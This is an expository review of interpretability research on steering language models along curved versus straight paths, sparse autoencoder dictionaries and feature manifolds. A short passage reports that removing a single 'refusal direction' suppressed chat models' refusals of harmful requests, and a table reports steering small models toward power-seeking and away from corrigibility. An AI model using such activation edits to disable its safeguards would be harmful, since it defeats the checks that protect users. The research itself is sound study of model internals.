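Weekdays and letters are separate answers, but Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, steered a quantity that varies more finely. They gave Llama 3.2 1B lists of whole numbers drawn at random from a bell curve. After about a hundred numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched that bell curve. When the researchers varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the standard deviation at 100, the activations traced a curve.

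They then steered activations for a mean of 300 towards those for a mean of 700. On the straight path, the outputs reached a mean of 500 but became much more spread out. On a spline through the averages, the spread stayed close to 100. An activation halfway along the straight path can be pictured as producing an even mixture of the two bell curves, which has a mean of 500 but a standard deviation of 224. The researchers show the actual widening only in plots, so its exact size is hard to state.

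Sarfati and colleagues also steered with linear probes, which they trained to recognise nine means between 300 and 700. They used the probes' directions to define a path that turns gradually. Steering along this path kept the spread of the outputs steady only for means between 300 and 500. Steering along one fixed probe direction widened the spread, as the straight path had.

Someone outside the team has since repeated the steering experiments and found the same contrast between straight and curved paths. They could not reproduce one detail, the reported similarity between interpolated and trained probes, even with the original code.

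The model's own outputs also widened when a list switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, and they took about 300 tokens to narrow again. So although the straight path leaves the curve that corresponds to a standard deviation of 100, it may still pass through states that the model enters when it is uncertain. The widening is still an unwanted side effect for anyone who wants to change only the mean.

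Sarfati and colleagues also could not reconstruct the activations for all combinations of mean and spread by adding a curve for the mean to a curve for the spread. This counts against any account in which the representations of separate concepts add together, including Bhalla and colleagues' sum of manifolds, unless mean and spread count as a single two-dimensional concept.

Bhalla and colleagues also used steering to show that the shapes in their Llama catalogue affect behaviour. They moved activations between the averages for two values, such as Wednesday and Thursday, and the probabilities of the corresponding words changed smoothly. They report the same for colour names and descriptions of temperature. This is evidence that the activations affect behaviour, but it does little to distinguish steering along a curve from steering along a straight line, because the two paths between neighbouring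 days almost coincide and the plots don't include a second path for comparison.

### Personality and power-seeking

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested curved paths on eight behaviours of more practical interest than weekdays, using two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Phi-3.5-mini. These behaviours have no obvious sequence of values to fit a spline through, so the researchers used kernel PCA, which is PCA on an enlarged set of coordinates that includes products of the original ones. A flat surface in the larger space can be curved in the original. For example, *x*² + *y*² = 1 is a linear equation in *x*² and *y*² but describes a circle in *x* and *y*. The method takes a straight step in the larger space, maps it back approximately, and restores whatever part of the activation the mapping lost.

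The first four rows of the table give the percentage-point rise in the probability of choosing the answer that matches the behaviour when given two options. The last four rows give the rise in a score out of 100 that a language model assigned to free text. "Corrigible" means willing to accept correction.

| Behaviour | Llama, curve | Llama, line | Phi, curve | Phi, line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
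| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Corrigible | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Raval and colleagues conclude that the curved method "consistently outperforms" the straight one, but it did better in seven of the eight comparisons on two-option questions and in only three of the eight on free text, where it lost four and tied one. Straight steering had tiny effects on Phi's two-option answers, yet it raised the same model's free-text scores by 61 to 90 points. Perhaps the steps were too small for the two-option questions.

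The researchers also tested both methods on artificial data spread over spheres. The methods did about equally well on nearly flat spheres, but on strongly curved ones the straight method strayed roughly three times as far from the surface. So curvature can cause the failures that the off-manifold argument predicts.

The evidence that real activations are curved enough is weaker. Raval and colleagues trained autoencoders to compress activations, then compared the length of the shortest route between two points, measured in activation space, with the straight-line distance between the points' compressed versions. They take ratios far from 1 as evidence against a flat geometry, but by their definition a decoder that stretched a flat space threefold would give a ratio of 3 everywhere.

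### What straight lines achieve, and when they fail

Steering along a straight line has had notable successes with behaviours of this kind. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that controls refusal in chat models. Removing it suppressed refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made models refuse harmless ones. In 2025 Runjin Chen and colleagues used "persona vectors" to monitor and control character traits. It is hard to imagine a curve for refusal like the one for weekdays, because refusal has no cycle and no agreed set of intermediate values.

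Later work on refusal went beyond one direction. Raval and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Tom Wollschläger and colleagues that analyses refusal using cones. A cone contains every vector that can be made by adding several fixed vectors, each scaled by a non-negative amount. Refusal could therefore have several dimensions without lying on a curve. That would fit either an atomic account with a few related atoms or a multidimensional account.

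Steering vectors also fail often enough to need an explanation. They may work on average yet have no effect on some inputs, or the opposite effect. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for measurements that predict this. He trained vectors for Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of two-option questions about assistant behaviour and personality, and found two useful predictors:

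- **Agreement.** Each training pair gives its own difference between activations with and without the behaviour. Steering was more reliable when these differences pointed in similar directions, as measured by their cosine similarity to the average.
- **Separation.** Steering was also more reliable when the two groups of activations overlapped less along the steering direction.

Low agreement could come from a curve. Suppose the days of the week lie on a ring, and we want one vector that moves any day forward by one. The step from Monday to Tuesday points in nearly the opposite direction to the step from Thursday to Friday, and the seven steps add up to zero, so their average is zero. A rotation, however, would move every day forward correctly. Braun similarly suspects that a straight direction is too simple for many behaviours. But low agreement could also mean that one label covers several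 unrelated behaviours, each with its own atom, or that the examples are noisy.

He also compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. The resulting vectors for a given behaviour pointed in different directions but worked about equally well. That counts against the idea that each behaviour has only one effective direction, though the vectors might share a component that produces the behaviour and differ only in parts that don't affect it.

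*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) attributes at least part of the problem to the steering vector itself. It measures how sharply a model's behaviour responds to small changes in the vector. This sharpness is also a kind of curvature, but of the response rather than of a surface on which activations lie. Steering along the most sensitive directions reversed the intended behaviour 53 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the condition. Removing these directions from a steering vector typically shortened it by less than 3 per cent and barely changed its direction, but cut its sensitivity to a quarter in the median case. If a slightly different straight line steers more reliably, some failures that people now blame on curved concepts will have a simpler cause.

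### How much a better curve would prove

Goodfire, where many of Wurgaft and colleagues work, advertises "cleaner, more targeted behavior changes" from steering along manifolds. The experiments support this claim for ordered concepts with known values, when the alternative is a single straight line. Part of the advantage comes from the extra information in the curve. In 64 dimensions, it takes 128 numbers to specify a line between two averages and 5,824 to specify the curve for ages, which passes through 91 averages. For letters and ages, the researchers also supplied the correct order. A fair test would leave out some ages when fitting the curve, then check whether steering to their positions produces the missing ages.

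Better control also doesn't show that the model uses the curve to reach its answer. Wurgaft and colleagues deliberately steered at a late layer, layer 28, where the model should already have worked out the answer. Feucht and colleagues found that the same model adds months as ordinary numbers and only then forms a ring for the resulting month, before layer 28. Steering around a ring at layer 28 therefore changes an answer the model has already computed, possibly without moving around any ring of months.

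Wurgaft and colleagues leave refusal, sycophancy and persuasion to future work, and acknowledge that a different kind of structure may be needed for them. An advantage for curved steering would matter most in practice for these behaviors. Establishing one would require comparing it with the best available straight vector at matched strengths, and scoring fluency and side effects. Raval and colleagues' mixed results on free text suggest that such an advantage is far from certain.

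## What an ordinary sparse dictionary does with a manifold

Fitting a curve requires someone to choose the concept first. Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't, but each of its atoms is a single direction. If a concept lies on a curve, the SAE has to represent the curve with several directions, and there is more than one way to do this.

### Two ways to build a circle

If a dictionary has *n* atoms spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin, and only one atom can be active at a time, the best choice for any point on the circle is the nearest atom. The squared error is then sin² of the angle between the point and that atom. It is largest halfway between neighbouring atoms, where it equals sin²(π/*n*), or 0.146 for eight atoms and 0.0024 for 64.

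Three atoms spaced 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every point on the circle with zero error if two can be active at a time. A point between the first and second atoms, at an angle *θ* from the first, is the sum of the first atom at strength sin(120° − *θ*)/sin 120° and the second at strength sin *θ*/sin 120°. At 30 degrees, the strengths are about 1.15 and 0.58.

A reader would list 64 narrow concepts that never occur together from the first dictionary but three broad ones from the second, and might not notice that those three make sense only in combination. Both dictionaries rebuild the circle almost perfectly, so we can't tell from a low reconstruction error which description is right, or whether either is.

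### Capture, tiling and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues have names for these outcomes. A dictionary *captures* a manifold to within a distance *ε* if some fixed group of atoms *S*, no larger than the manifold's ambient dimension, satisfies

‖*x* − Σ *zᵢDᵢ*‖ ≤ *ε*

for every point *x* on the manifold, where the sum runs over the atoms in *S*, *Dᵢ* is an atom and *zᵢ* its strength. The group has to be small, and the same group has to work everywhere on the manifold.

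In *tiling*, each atom is active on only one region, and the combination of active atoms shows where a point lies. If the sets of atoms active in different regions hardly overlap, as with the 64 atoms on the circle, the dictionary has *shattered* the manifold. In *dilution*, several partly redundant atoms are active at each point, and nearby points share many of them, but no group with as few atoms as the ambient dimension can rebuild the manifold.

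The definition of capture allows only two atoms for a circle, because a circle's ambient dimension is 2. But two atoms whose strengths can't be negative reach only the wedge between them, so covering the whole circle takes three. The three-atom dictionary exceeds the limit by one, although it is clearly the sort of compact solution the definition is meant to describe.

Bhalla and colleagues also prove a subspace-recovery theorem, which gives conditions that guarantee capture:

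- The manifold lies in a flat space of *k* dimensions, and some *k* atoms in the dictionary span exactly that space.
- No two atoms in the dictionary are too closely aligned. The size of their cosine similarity, ignoring its sign, must stay below 1/(2*k* − 1), which is one third for a circle.
- The SAE rebuilds every point on the manifold with an error of at most *λ*.

The *k* atoms then capture the manifold to within a fixed multiple of *λ*. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such atoms, and the second condition excludes tiling almost by assumption, because neighbouring tiles point in similar directions. Even the three-atom circle fails it, since arrows 120 degrees apart have a cosine similarity of −0.5. The condition allows at most two atoms in the circle's plane, and two atoms can't cover the whole circle without negative strengths. The proof avoids this problem by replacing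 the SAE's encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, an idealized procedure that picks atoms one by one and can give them negative strengths. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that a trained encoder differs from this procedure, so the theorem is best read as a description of the ideal case.

### Shapes with known answers

To see what training does, they first built data in which they knew every manifold. They used eight shapes: circles, spheres, doughnuts, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. They made six versions of each, rescaled the resulting 48 manifolds to the same average size, and placed them at random orientations in a 128-dimensional space. Each test point was the sum of one point from each of four manifolds. They then trained SAEs with 512 atoms, allowing between 3 and 25 to be active at once.

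The capture score measured how much of a manifold's contribution could be rebuilt using only the few atoms whose directions best covered it. The score was highest when about four atoms were active. Unrelated manifolds shared atoms when fewer were active, while with many more, redundant atoms were also active at each point and diluted the manifolds.

Capture peaked at four active atoms, which is surprisingly few. The 48 manifolds have an average ambient dimension of about 2.6, so four of them usually need about ten dimensions, which four active atoms can't rebuild exactly. The peak therefore shows only that capture was better there than at other settings. The benchmark is also fairly easy, because the 48 manifolds need about 126 dimensions in total and 128 are available. Superposition in a language model is presumably far heavier.

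### Five kinds of dictionary on Llama

Bhalla and colleagues then trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, where they had catalogued curves for weekdays, colours and other concepts. The standard type penalises the total strength of the active atoms, and JumpReLU sets any strength below a learned threshold to zero. TopK keeps a fixed number of atoms for each activation, while BatchTopK fixes only the average number. Matryoshka SAEs contain smaller dictionaries nested inside larger ones. Each dictionary had either 32,768 or 65,536 atoms. They analysed only the dictionaries that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance in the activations.

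None of the SAE types captured the manifolds compactly. Reconstruction improved as the researchers allowed more atoms for each manifold, and levelled off only well beyond the manifold's ambient dimension. They conclude that current SAEs dilute manifolds.

The ambient dimension is a strict standard, though, because using two opposite atoms for each dimension would double the count and still give a compact description. The reported curve is also an average over manifolds and SAE types, which could hide a concept that one type captures well. And the 85 per cent threshold allows crude solutions, since five atoms spaced around a circle, with one active at a time, explain 88 per cent of its variance.

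For prompts that name a year, the researchers plotted the strength of each SAE's ten most relevant atoms against the year. The plots resemble the tuning curves that neuroscientists draw for cells in a population code. Some atoms carried information about the decade, while others responded to the last digit and became active once every ten years.

An atom that responds to 1907, 1917 and 1927 covers one region of a ring with a period of ten, which would fit a helix. It doesn't cover one region of a curve that runs from the earliest year to the latest. But "ends in 7" and "in the 1920s" are also reasonable atomic features, and ten of each kind could together identify any year in a century, so this part of the evidence fits both the manifold and the atomic accounts.

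Temperature is a clearer case of tiling. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language companion to the paper, gives an example in which one atom, with the automatic label "Cold weather and its effects", is active at one end of the curve. Another, labelled as extreme heat, is active at the other end. Each label is accurate for its region, but neither describes a temperature scale.

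### Regrouping the atoms

If a dictionary scatters a manifold over many atoms, it may be possible to regroup them afterwards. Engels and colleagues grouped atoms by direction, but this can fail because atoms that capture the same manifold may be at right angles, and atoms covering opposite sides of a ring point in opposite directions. Bhalla and colleagues instead looked at which atoms are active together.

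Simple counts of shared activity are misleading. An atom that is active on 90 per cent of all texts will accompany almost everything. The researchers therefore used the Ising model, which physicists devised for magnets and neuroscientists later applied to groups of cells. It sets *sᵢ* to 1 if atom *i* is active and −1 if it isn't, and gives each pattern of activity a probability proportional to

exp(Σ *Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ* + Σ *hᵢsᵢ*)

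where the first sum runs over pairs of atoms. The number *hᵢ* accounts for how often an atom is active overall, and the coupling *Jᵢⱼ* for any direct link between two atoms.

With only two atoms, the coupling has a simple formula:

*J* = ¼ ln[(both × neither)/(only the first × only the second)]

Suppose two atoms are each active in 100 of 1,000 texts. If they are unrelated, we expect both to be active in 10 texts, and their coupling *J* is 0. If both are active in 40 texts, *J* is 0.56, and if both are active in only one, it is −0.63. With a full dictionary, the model fits all the couplings at once, so two atoms linked only through a third should have a coupling of zero.

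The signs of the couplings indicate how the dictionary represents a manifold. Under capture, the same few atoms are active at every point, so their couplings are mostly positive. Under shattering, when one atom is active the others are not, so the couplings are mostly negative. Dilution gives a mixture of signs. An algorithm then groups atoms with strong couplings of either sign into communities, and the researchers check whether each community's activity is concentrated in a few dimensions.

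On the artificial data, this method recovered the groups of atoms for all eight types of shape. The groups were cleanest when roughly 8 to 16 atoms were active. In a BatchTopK SAE for Llama, it recovered temperature, colours and political bias without those concepts being specified in advance. It also found a new manifold for uncertainty in scientific writing, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision.

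The couplings aren't enough to identify a manifold. Atoms for greyhounds and beagles would rarely be active together even if each breed were a separate feature, so they would have a negative coupling, just like two tiles, while atoms for tennis and Wimbledon would have a positive one. The check on dimensions helps, but the activity of ordinary atoms that often occur together can also be concentrated in a few dimensions. The new manifold is therefore a hypothesis that needs the controls and patching tests used for weekdays and numbers.

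The Ising model's advantage over simpler methods is also uncertain. The researchers compared five similarity measures on nine atoms, three each for colours, days and temperature. Ising couplings separated the three concepts cleanly and cosine similarity failed, but the conditional probability that one atom is active given that another is did about as well as the Ising model. So small a test can't establish much.

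Bhalla and colleagues call this regrouping "a workaround, not a solution". Many atoms respond to a mixture of things, which makes the couplings harder to distinguish, and in a diluted dictionary the communities may have no clear boundaries. Goodfire would prefer dictionaries built to find manifolds from the start, and some existing designs already use blocks of atoms as their units.

### What each encoder can separate

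How a dictionary divides a manifold depends partly on its encoder. When Bhalla and colleagues marked which atom was strongest at each point around the weekday ring, the standard SAE divided the space along straight lines, while TopK divided it by angle.

Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) had predicted such differences in *Projecting Assumptions*. An atom in a ReLU encoder is active when a weighted sum of the activation's numbers exceeds some threshold, which means it is active everywhere on one side of a flat boundary. A single atom can therefore stand for a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all the others. A TopK atom is active only when its score is among the k highest, so it covers roughly a range of angles. But TopK always uses the same number of atoms, whether a concept needs two dimensions or fifty.

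| Encoder | An atom is active | Concepts it suits |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | on one side of a flat boundary | those that a flat boundary separates from the rest, with any number of dimensions |
| TopK | where it is among the *k* strongest atoms | those that differ in angle, all with about the same number of dimensions |
| SpaDE | near a particular point | those that are far apart, with any number of dimensions |

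SpaDE, their own alternative, measures the distance from an activation to each of a set of learned points and converts the distances into strengths, most of them zero, that add up to 1.

One test of the assumptions used artificial clusters in a plane, some close to the origin and some further out. Atoms were graded by F1 score, which is 1 if an atom is active for every point in a cluster and no others. The best ReLU and JumpReLU atoms scored 1 on an outer cluster that a straight line could cut off, but never above 0.5 on an inner cluster that no line could isolate. SpaDE scored 1 on both. In a second experiment, with clusters of 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when it could use more atoms than the cluster had dimensions. The other encoders adjusted the number of atoms to the cluster.

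SpaDE probably succeeded partly because of the choice of data. Hindupur and colleagues studied mutually exclusive concepts, so each data point belonged to one cluster. An activation in a language model usually combines many concepts. If a model added one of seven weekdays to one of twelve months, 19 atoms could cover both concepts, but a dictionary of points would need 84, one for each combination. Bhalla and colleagues prove more generally that points spread over a sum of manifolds don't lie on the separate manifolds. When they trained SpaDE on Llama, it explained only about 62 per cent of the variance.

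### Why wide dictionaries keep splitting

The training objective also favours tiling, because dictionaries with more tiles can rebuild the circle exactly at a lower penalty. If the two atoms nearest each point, one on either side, rebuild it exactly, and the penalty is the sum of their strengths (the L1 penalty), then the average penalty around the circle is tan(π/*n*)/(π/*n*) for *n* atoms. That is 1.65 for three atoms, 1.27 for four, 1.05 for eight and 1.001 for 64.

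Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, shows how general this is. If two atoms together reconstruct an activation, a single atom pointing in its direction can do so with less total strength. For example, suppose a text activates an atom for tennis and another for England, at right angles and each at strength 1. Their total strength is 2, while a single atom for English tennis would need only 1.41. With unlimited atoms, the best dictionary therefore has one for every *ray* of data, meaning every direction in which data points lie from a central point that the SAE also learns. A feature that varies along a line needs one or two atoms, but a circle has infinitely many rays, so the dictionary can keep splitting it as more atoms are added.

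We can't tell from feature splitting alone whether a network has learned atomic features or a manifold. The training objective would lead a wide dictionary to tile a ring of weekdays with separate atoms even if the network represented them as a perfect ring. The objective also favours adding an atom for a combination of separate features, such as "English" and "tennis", so splitting can occur without a manifold.

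Dorrell's theory assumes an ideal encoder that always finds the best strengths, so it may not apply to real SAEs. But there is some support for another of its predictions, that no atom in an optimal dictionary should be active *only* when another one is, as "labrador" would be with "dog". Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of atoms in an SAE for GPT-2 and found no violations on the kind of text it was trained on, though violations appeared on French, German and computer code. This result doesn't show that the SAE would split without end.

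### Can one manifold use up a dictionary?

If splitting a common manifold always lowers the loss, a larger dictionary might spend its extra atoms there and never reach rare concepts. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this would happen. Their model treats training as the allocation of *N* atoms among features. Feature *i* occurs with frequency *pᵢ* and contributes a loss *Lᵢ*(*nᵢ*) when it has *nᵢ* atoms, and training minimizes

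Σ *pᵢLᵢ*(*nᵢ*)

If every feature is a single atom, a dictionary of *N* atoms represents the *N* most common features, and a dictionary twice as large finds twice as many. For manifolds, suppose that frequency falls with rank *i* as *i*^−(1+*α*), and that the loss on each manifold falls as *n*^−*β*, where *n* is the number of atoms used for it. If *β* is larger than *α*, extra atoms on a manifold soon stop being useful, and the number of features found still grows in proportion to *N*. If *β* is smaller, the number grows only as *N*^((1+*β*)/(1+*α*)). With *α* at 0.5 and *β* at 0.05, a dictionary ten times larger finds only five times as many features.

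A single manifold can take up most of a dictionary's atoms. In one simulation, the most common feature was a manifold on which the loss fell very slowly as atoms were added, and each of the other features needed only one atom. Out of 100 million atoms, about 97 million went to the manifold, and the dictionary found only 3 million features.

The total loss falls as a power of *N* in both regimes, so when scaling results show a steady improvement in reconstruction, the larger dictionaries could be learning new features or splitting old ones into smaller pieces.

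Whether real SAEs are in the bad regime depends on two exponents, *α* and *β*, whose values are unknown. On hollow spheres with 6 to 8 dimensions, Michaud and colleagues measured a *β* of about 0.05. To estimate *α*, they used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, and found that an atom's frequency scaled as its rank to the power −0.57 in one SAE and −0.74 in another. They take this to suggest an *α* of about 0.5 to 0.7. But by their own formula the power should equal −(1 + *α*), which would make *α* negative and put the SAEs in the harmless regime. Neither reading is secure, because the frequencies of atoms may also differ from those of the features behind them.

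Their best reason for optimism comes from another experiment, in which they let the distance from the centre vary between 0.5 and 2, so that the hollow spheres became thick shells. The loss then stopped improving at about two atoms per dimension, one in each direction, which is close to capture. They consider thick shells more realistic because the intensity of real features varies, as Engels and colleagues saw for weekdays.

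Dorrell's argument implies that tiling should lower the loss for thick shells as well, since all the points on one ray can share an atom. The encoder probably prevents this, because a ReLU atom has a flat boundary, which can't cut a narrow slice from a thick ring. An atom with a threshold of 0.9, for example, is active within 26 degrees of its direction at radius 1, within 63 degrees at radius 2, and never at radius 0.5. A TopK encoder might be able to cut such a slice, since it divides the space by angle, but Michaud and colleagues tried only ReLU and JumpReLU encoders. Their reassuring result may therefore not hold for the TopK dictionaries that many researchers now use.

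Michaud and colleagues also looked for signs of crowding in Gemma Scope. If thousands of atoms lay on a low-dimensional manifold, neighbouring atoms would have to point in nearly the same direction. In SAEs for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, few atoms had such close neighbours, though some SAEs had between 10 and 100 atoms whose nearest neighbour had a cosine similarity above 0.97. In the one SAE they examined further, the nearest neighbour of each of these atoms was never active in 250 million tokens, so the pairs weren't dividing a manifold between them. This is good evidence against heavy tiling of circles, where about 26 atoms are enough to bring neighbours that close. It is weaker evidence about manifolds with more dimensions, because thousands of atoms can fit on a six-dimensional sphere without any two being that similar. Michaud and colleagues leave the question open.

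In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) asked whether geometry explains why SAEs improve faster at some layers than at others. They used 844 Gemma Scope SAEs from all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. For each layer, they estimated how quickly the error fell as the dictionary grew, along with four geometric properties of the activations, including intrinsic dimension and curvature. These properties predicted the rate of improvement in both models, and did so better than the layer's depth alone. However, most layers had only two dictionary sizes in common, so their estimated rates depend largely on the difference between two points.

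In an experiment with 150 artificial manifolds, Zaher and colleagues varied dimension and curvature separately. Intrinsic dimension determined how quickly error fell as the dictionary grew, and curvature determined how much error remained at the largest size. So curvature can limit how well an SAE reconstructs data, as the manifold account predicts. But for the Gemma models, the "manifold" is the whole cloud of activations at a layer, not the curve for one concept. A layer with more ordinary atoms active at once, each varying freely in strength, would also have a cloud with a higher intrinsic dimension that is harder to rebuild from a few atoms.

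## Testing whether dictionaries converge on the same atoms

Feature splitting fits both accounts, but agreement between dictionaries should better distinguish them. If a network builds its activations from atoms, dictionaries that differ only in random starting point, size or training text should contain many of the same ones. Dictionaries are less likely to match if their atoms are arbitrary pieces of a larger structure.

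### The same data with a different seed

SAE training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 atoms each on one layer of the small language model Pythia 160M. Both SAEs processed the same eight billion tokens in the same order, so they differed only in the seed.

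The researchers then paired each atom in one dictionary with an atom in the other, choosing the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once with the decoder's directions, which are the atoms themselves, and once with the encoder's directions. An atom counted as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. By this test, 42 per cent of the atoms were shared, compared with 30 per cent for SAEs with 131,072 atoms on Llama 3 8B.

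More seeds helped only a little. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the atoms in any one dictionary had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of these unmatched atoms still had a clear meaning. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its automatic label predicted its activity well, but its similarity to the atom it was paired with in the other dictionary was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose picked this example for its good label, and on average the unmatched atoms had worse labels than the shared ones.

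Some of the instability comes from the training method. Dictionaries overlapped less when they were larger or allowed more atoms to be active at once, and more when they were trained for longer. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller L1 dictionaries for GPT-2 had found that over 90 per cent of atoms were shared. Dictionaries can also look more stable than they are if they start from the same seed, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope did.

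Paulo and Belrose suggest that if some features are irreducibly nonlinear, different seeds might break them into directions in different ways. They didn't test this, but Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found some support for a related idea in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They estimated how likely each atom was to reappear in an independently trained SAE, across several models, layers and dictionary sizes. Stable atoms accounted for most of the SAEs' ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable atoms had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. But in artificial data with known multidimensional features, different seeds recovered the same subspace while choosing different atoms within it.

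For example, suppose that in a plane, one dictionary has atoms at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another has them at 60, 180 and 300. Either set can reconstruct any point in the plane with two active atoms. But each atom is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine similarity of 0.5, so at a threshold of 0.7 the dictionaries appear to share no atoms.

### Incomplete dictionaries and absorbed features

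Dictionary size, as well as the random seed, can affect which atoms an SAE learns. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, 2025) uses two techniques to test whether SAEs find a unique and complete list of atomic features. The first, SAE stitching, inserts atoms from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some of these atoms can replace similar existing atoms. Others improve the reconstruction when added, so the smaller dictionary must have lacked that information.

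The second technique trains a "meta-SAE" on the atoms of another SAE instead of on a model's activations. Atoms from large dictionaries often broke down into combinations resembling atoms from a smaller one, which should not happen if the larger dictionaries' atoms were indivisible. For example, an atom for English tennis might be the sum of one for England and one for tennis. Leask concludes that researchers should either look for indivisible units by other means or choose the dictionary size that suits their task.

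A different problem, which David Chanin and colleagues named feature absorption, can occur when one feature implies another. Paulo and Belrose give the example of a dictionary with one atom for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". On "lion", the second atom can also supply the information about the first letter, so the first atom stays inactive. The first atom's label is then wrong, and the error is hard to notice because readers wouldn't guess the exceptions. Absorption probably isn't the main cause of seed instability, though. Paulo and Belrose found no sign of it in their SAEs, but the available test was designed for a different part of the network.

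### The vocabulary game

Peng and colleagues accept that dictionaries vary in these ways, but argue that they would vary even if the network were built from atoms. They explain their theory with a game in which you invent a vocabulary for describing the situations in your life, using at most *K* words for each. If you see a tree beside a sidewalk every morning, you might save space by inventing the word "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree in a forest, you would then need a second word meaning "without the sidewalk". Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" take up no more space and are more flexible.

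Their uniqueness theorem makes this precise. It starts from Postulate 1, that activations are weighted sums of *M* atoms with at most *K* active at a time. It also assumes that every set of *K* atoms occurs together, with strengths that vary enough to fill all *K* dimensions. Now take any other dictionary, of *m* atoms with at most *k* active, that rebuilds every activation exactly. It must be the atomic dictionary, with its atoms possibly in a different order, if any of these conditions holds:

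- *m* = *M* and *k* = *K*
- *k* < *K*
- *m* < *M* and *k* < 2*K*

It follows that no exact dictionary can use fewer than *K* atoms per input, and that one with fewer than *M* atoms in total must use at least 2*K* of them for some input. The proof links each true atom to the atoms that reconstruct it in another dictionary. If that dictionary uses fewer than 2*K* atoms for every input, each true atom can be paired with a different atom in it, so it must contain at least *M* atoms.

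The theorem assumes that atoms exist, so it can't show that they do. It also excludes tiling from the comparison, because every dictionary it covers must meet Postulate 1's condition on the atoms. If *K* is 2 or more, that condition rules out any dictionary with three atoms in one plane, including any that tiles a flat ring.

### Why a small dictionary should find real atoms

Real SAEs are probably much smaller than *M*, and they rebuild activations only approximately. Peng and colleagues' second result, the recovery principle, covers this case. Let *pᵢ* be the share of inputs on which atom *i* is active, and let *T*(*m*) be the sum of these shares for all but the *m* most common atoms. A dictionary of size *m* that comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible error recovers every atom for which

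*pᵢ* ≥ *C* × *T*(*m*)

where *C* doesn't depend on *m* or *M*. As the dictionary grows, *T*(*m*) shrinks and the guarantee extends to rarer atoms. Two dictionaries can differ in many of their atoms and still share the common ones.

This result further requires that the dictionary use the right number of active atoms and that any two atoms sometimes appear without each other. If trees never appeared without sidewalks, a combined "sidewalktree" atom would work as well as a separate "tree" atom. The result also assumes that strengths vary freely, which excludes rings.

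The guarantee is also weak. If an atom's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank, the number of guaranteed atoms grows only with the square root of *m*, so a dictionary 32 times larger guarantees fewer than six times as many. If frequency is inversely proportional to rank, or falls more slowly than that, the theorem guarantees nothing useful. Michaud and colleagues' figures for Gemma Scope suggest that real frequencies may fall that slowly. But in Peng and colleagues' simulations, SAEs recovered far more atoms than the theorem guarantees.

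A separate theorem covers hierarchies, where a "dog" atom is never active without a "pet" atom. The directions are then no longer unique, because for any *λ* ≥ 0

*z*₁*a*₁ + *z*₂*a*₂ = (*z*₁ + *λz*₂)*a*₁ + *z*₂(*a*₂ − *λa*₁)

where 1 stands for "pet" and 2 for "dog". A dictionary can move part of the pet direction out of the dog atom without changing the total. But each atom is still active on exactly the same texts, and the theorem guarantees that a large enough dictionary recovers those patterns. Peng and colleagues used AI to prove the final versions of their theorems and checked them in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

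### Three tests on embedding models

Peng and colleagues used two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b, to test the theory's predictions about dictionary size, training text and the return of broad atoms. They trained TopK SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 atoms, on about 90 million texts.

In the first test, an atom counted as persistent if it had a one-to-one match in every larger dictionary, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For Gemini, three dictionaries were also trained a second time with new seeds.

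| Atoms in the dictionary | Matched with a new seed, Gemini | Matched in all larger sizes, Gemini | Matched in all larger sizes, Nemotron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 38.9% |

About 70 per cent of the atoms in the 4,096-atom dictionaries therefore persisted through five doublings in size. This is hard to reconcile with the view that larger dictionaries simply replace broad atoms with narrower ones. A much smaller share of atoms persisted from the 32,768-atom dictionaries, even though they needed matches in only two larger dictionaries. Most of this shortfall looks like seed instability, since nearly half the atoms had no match even in a dictionary of the same size.

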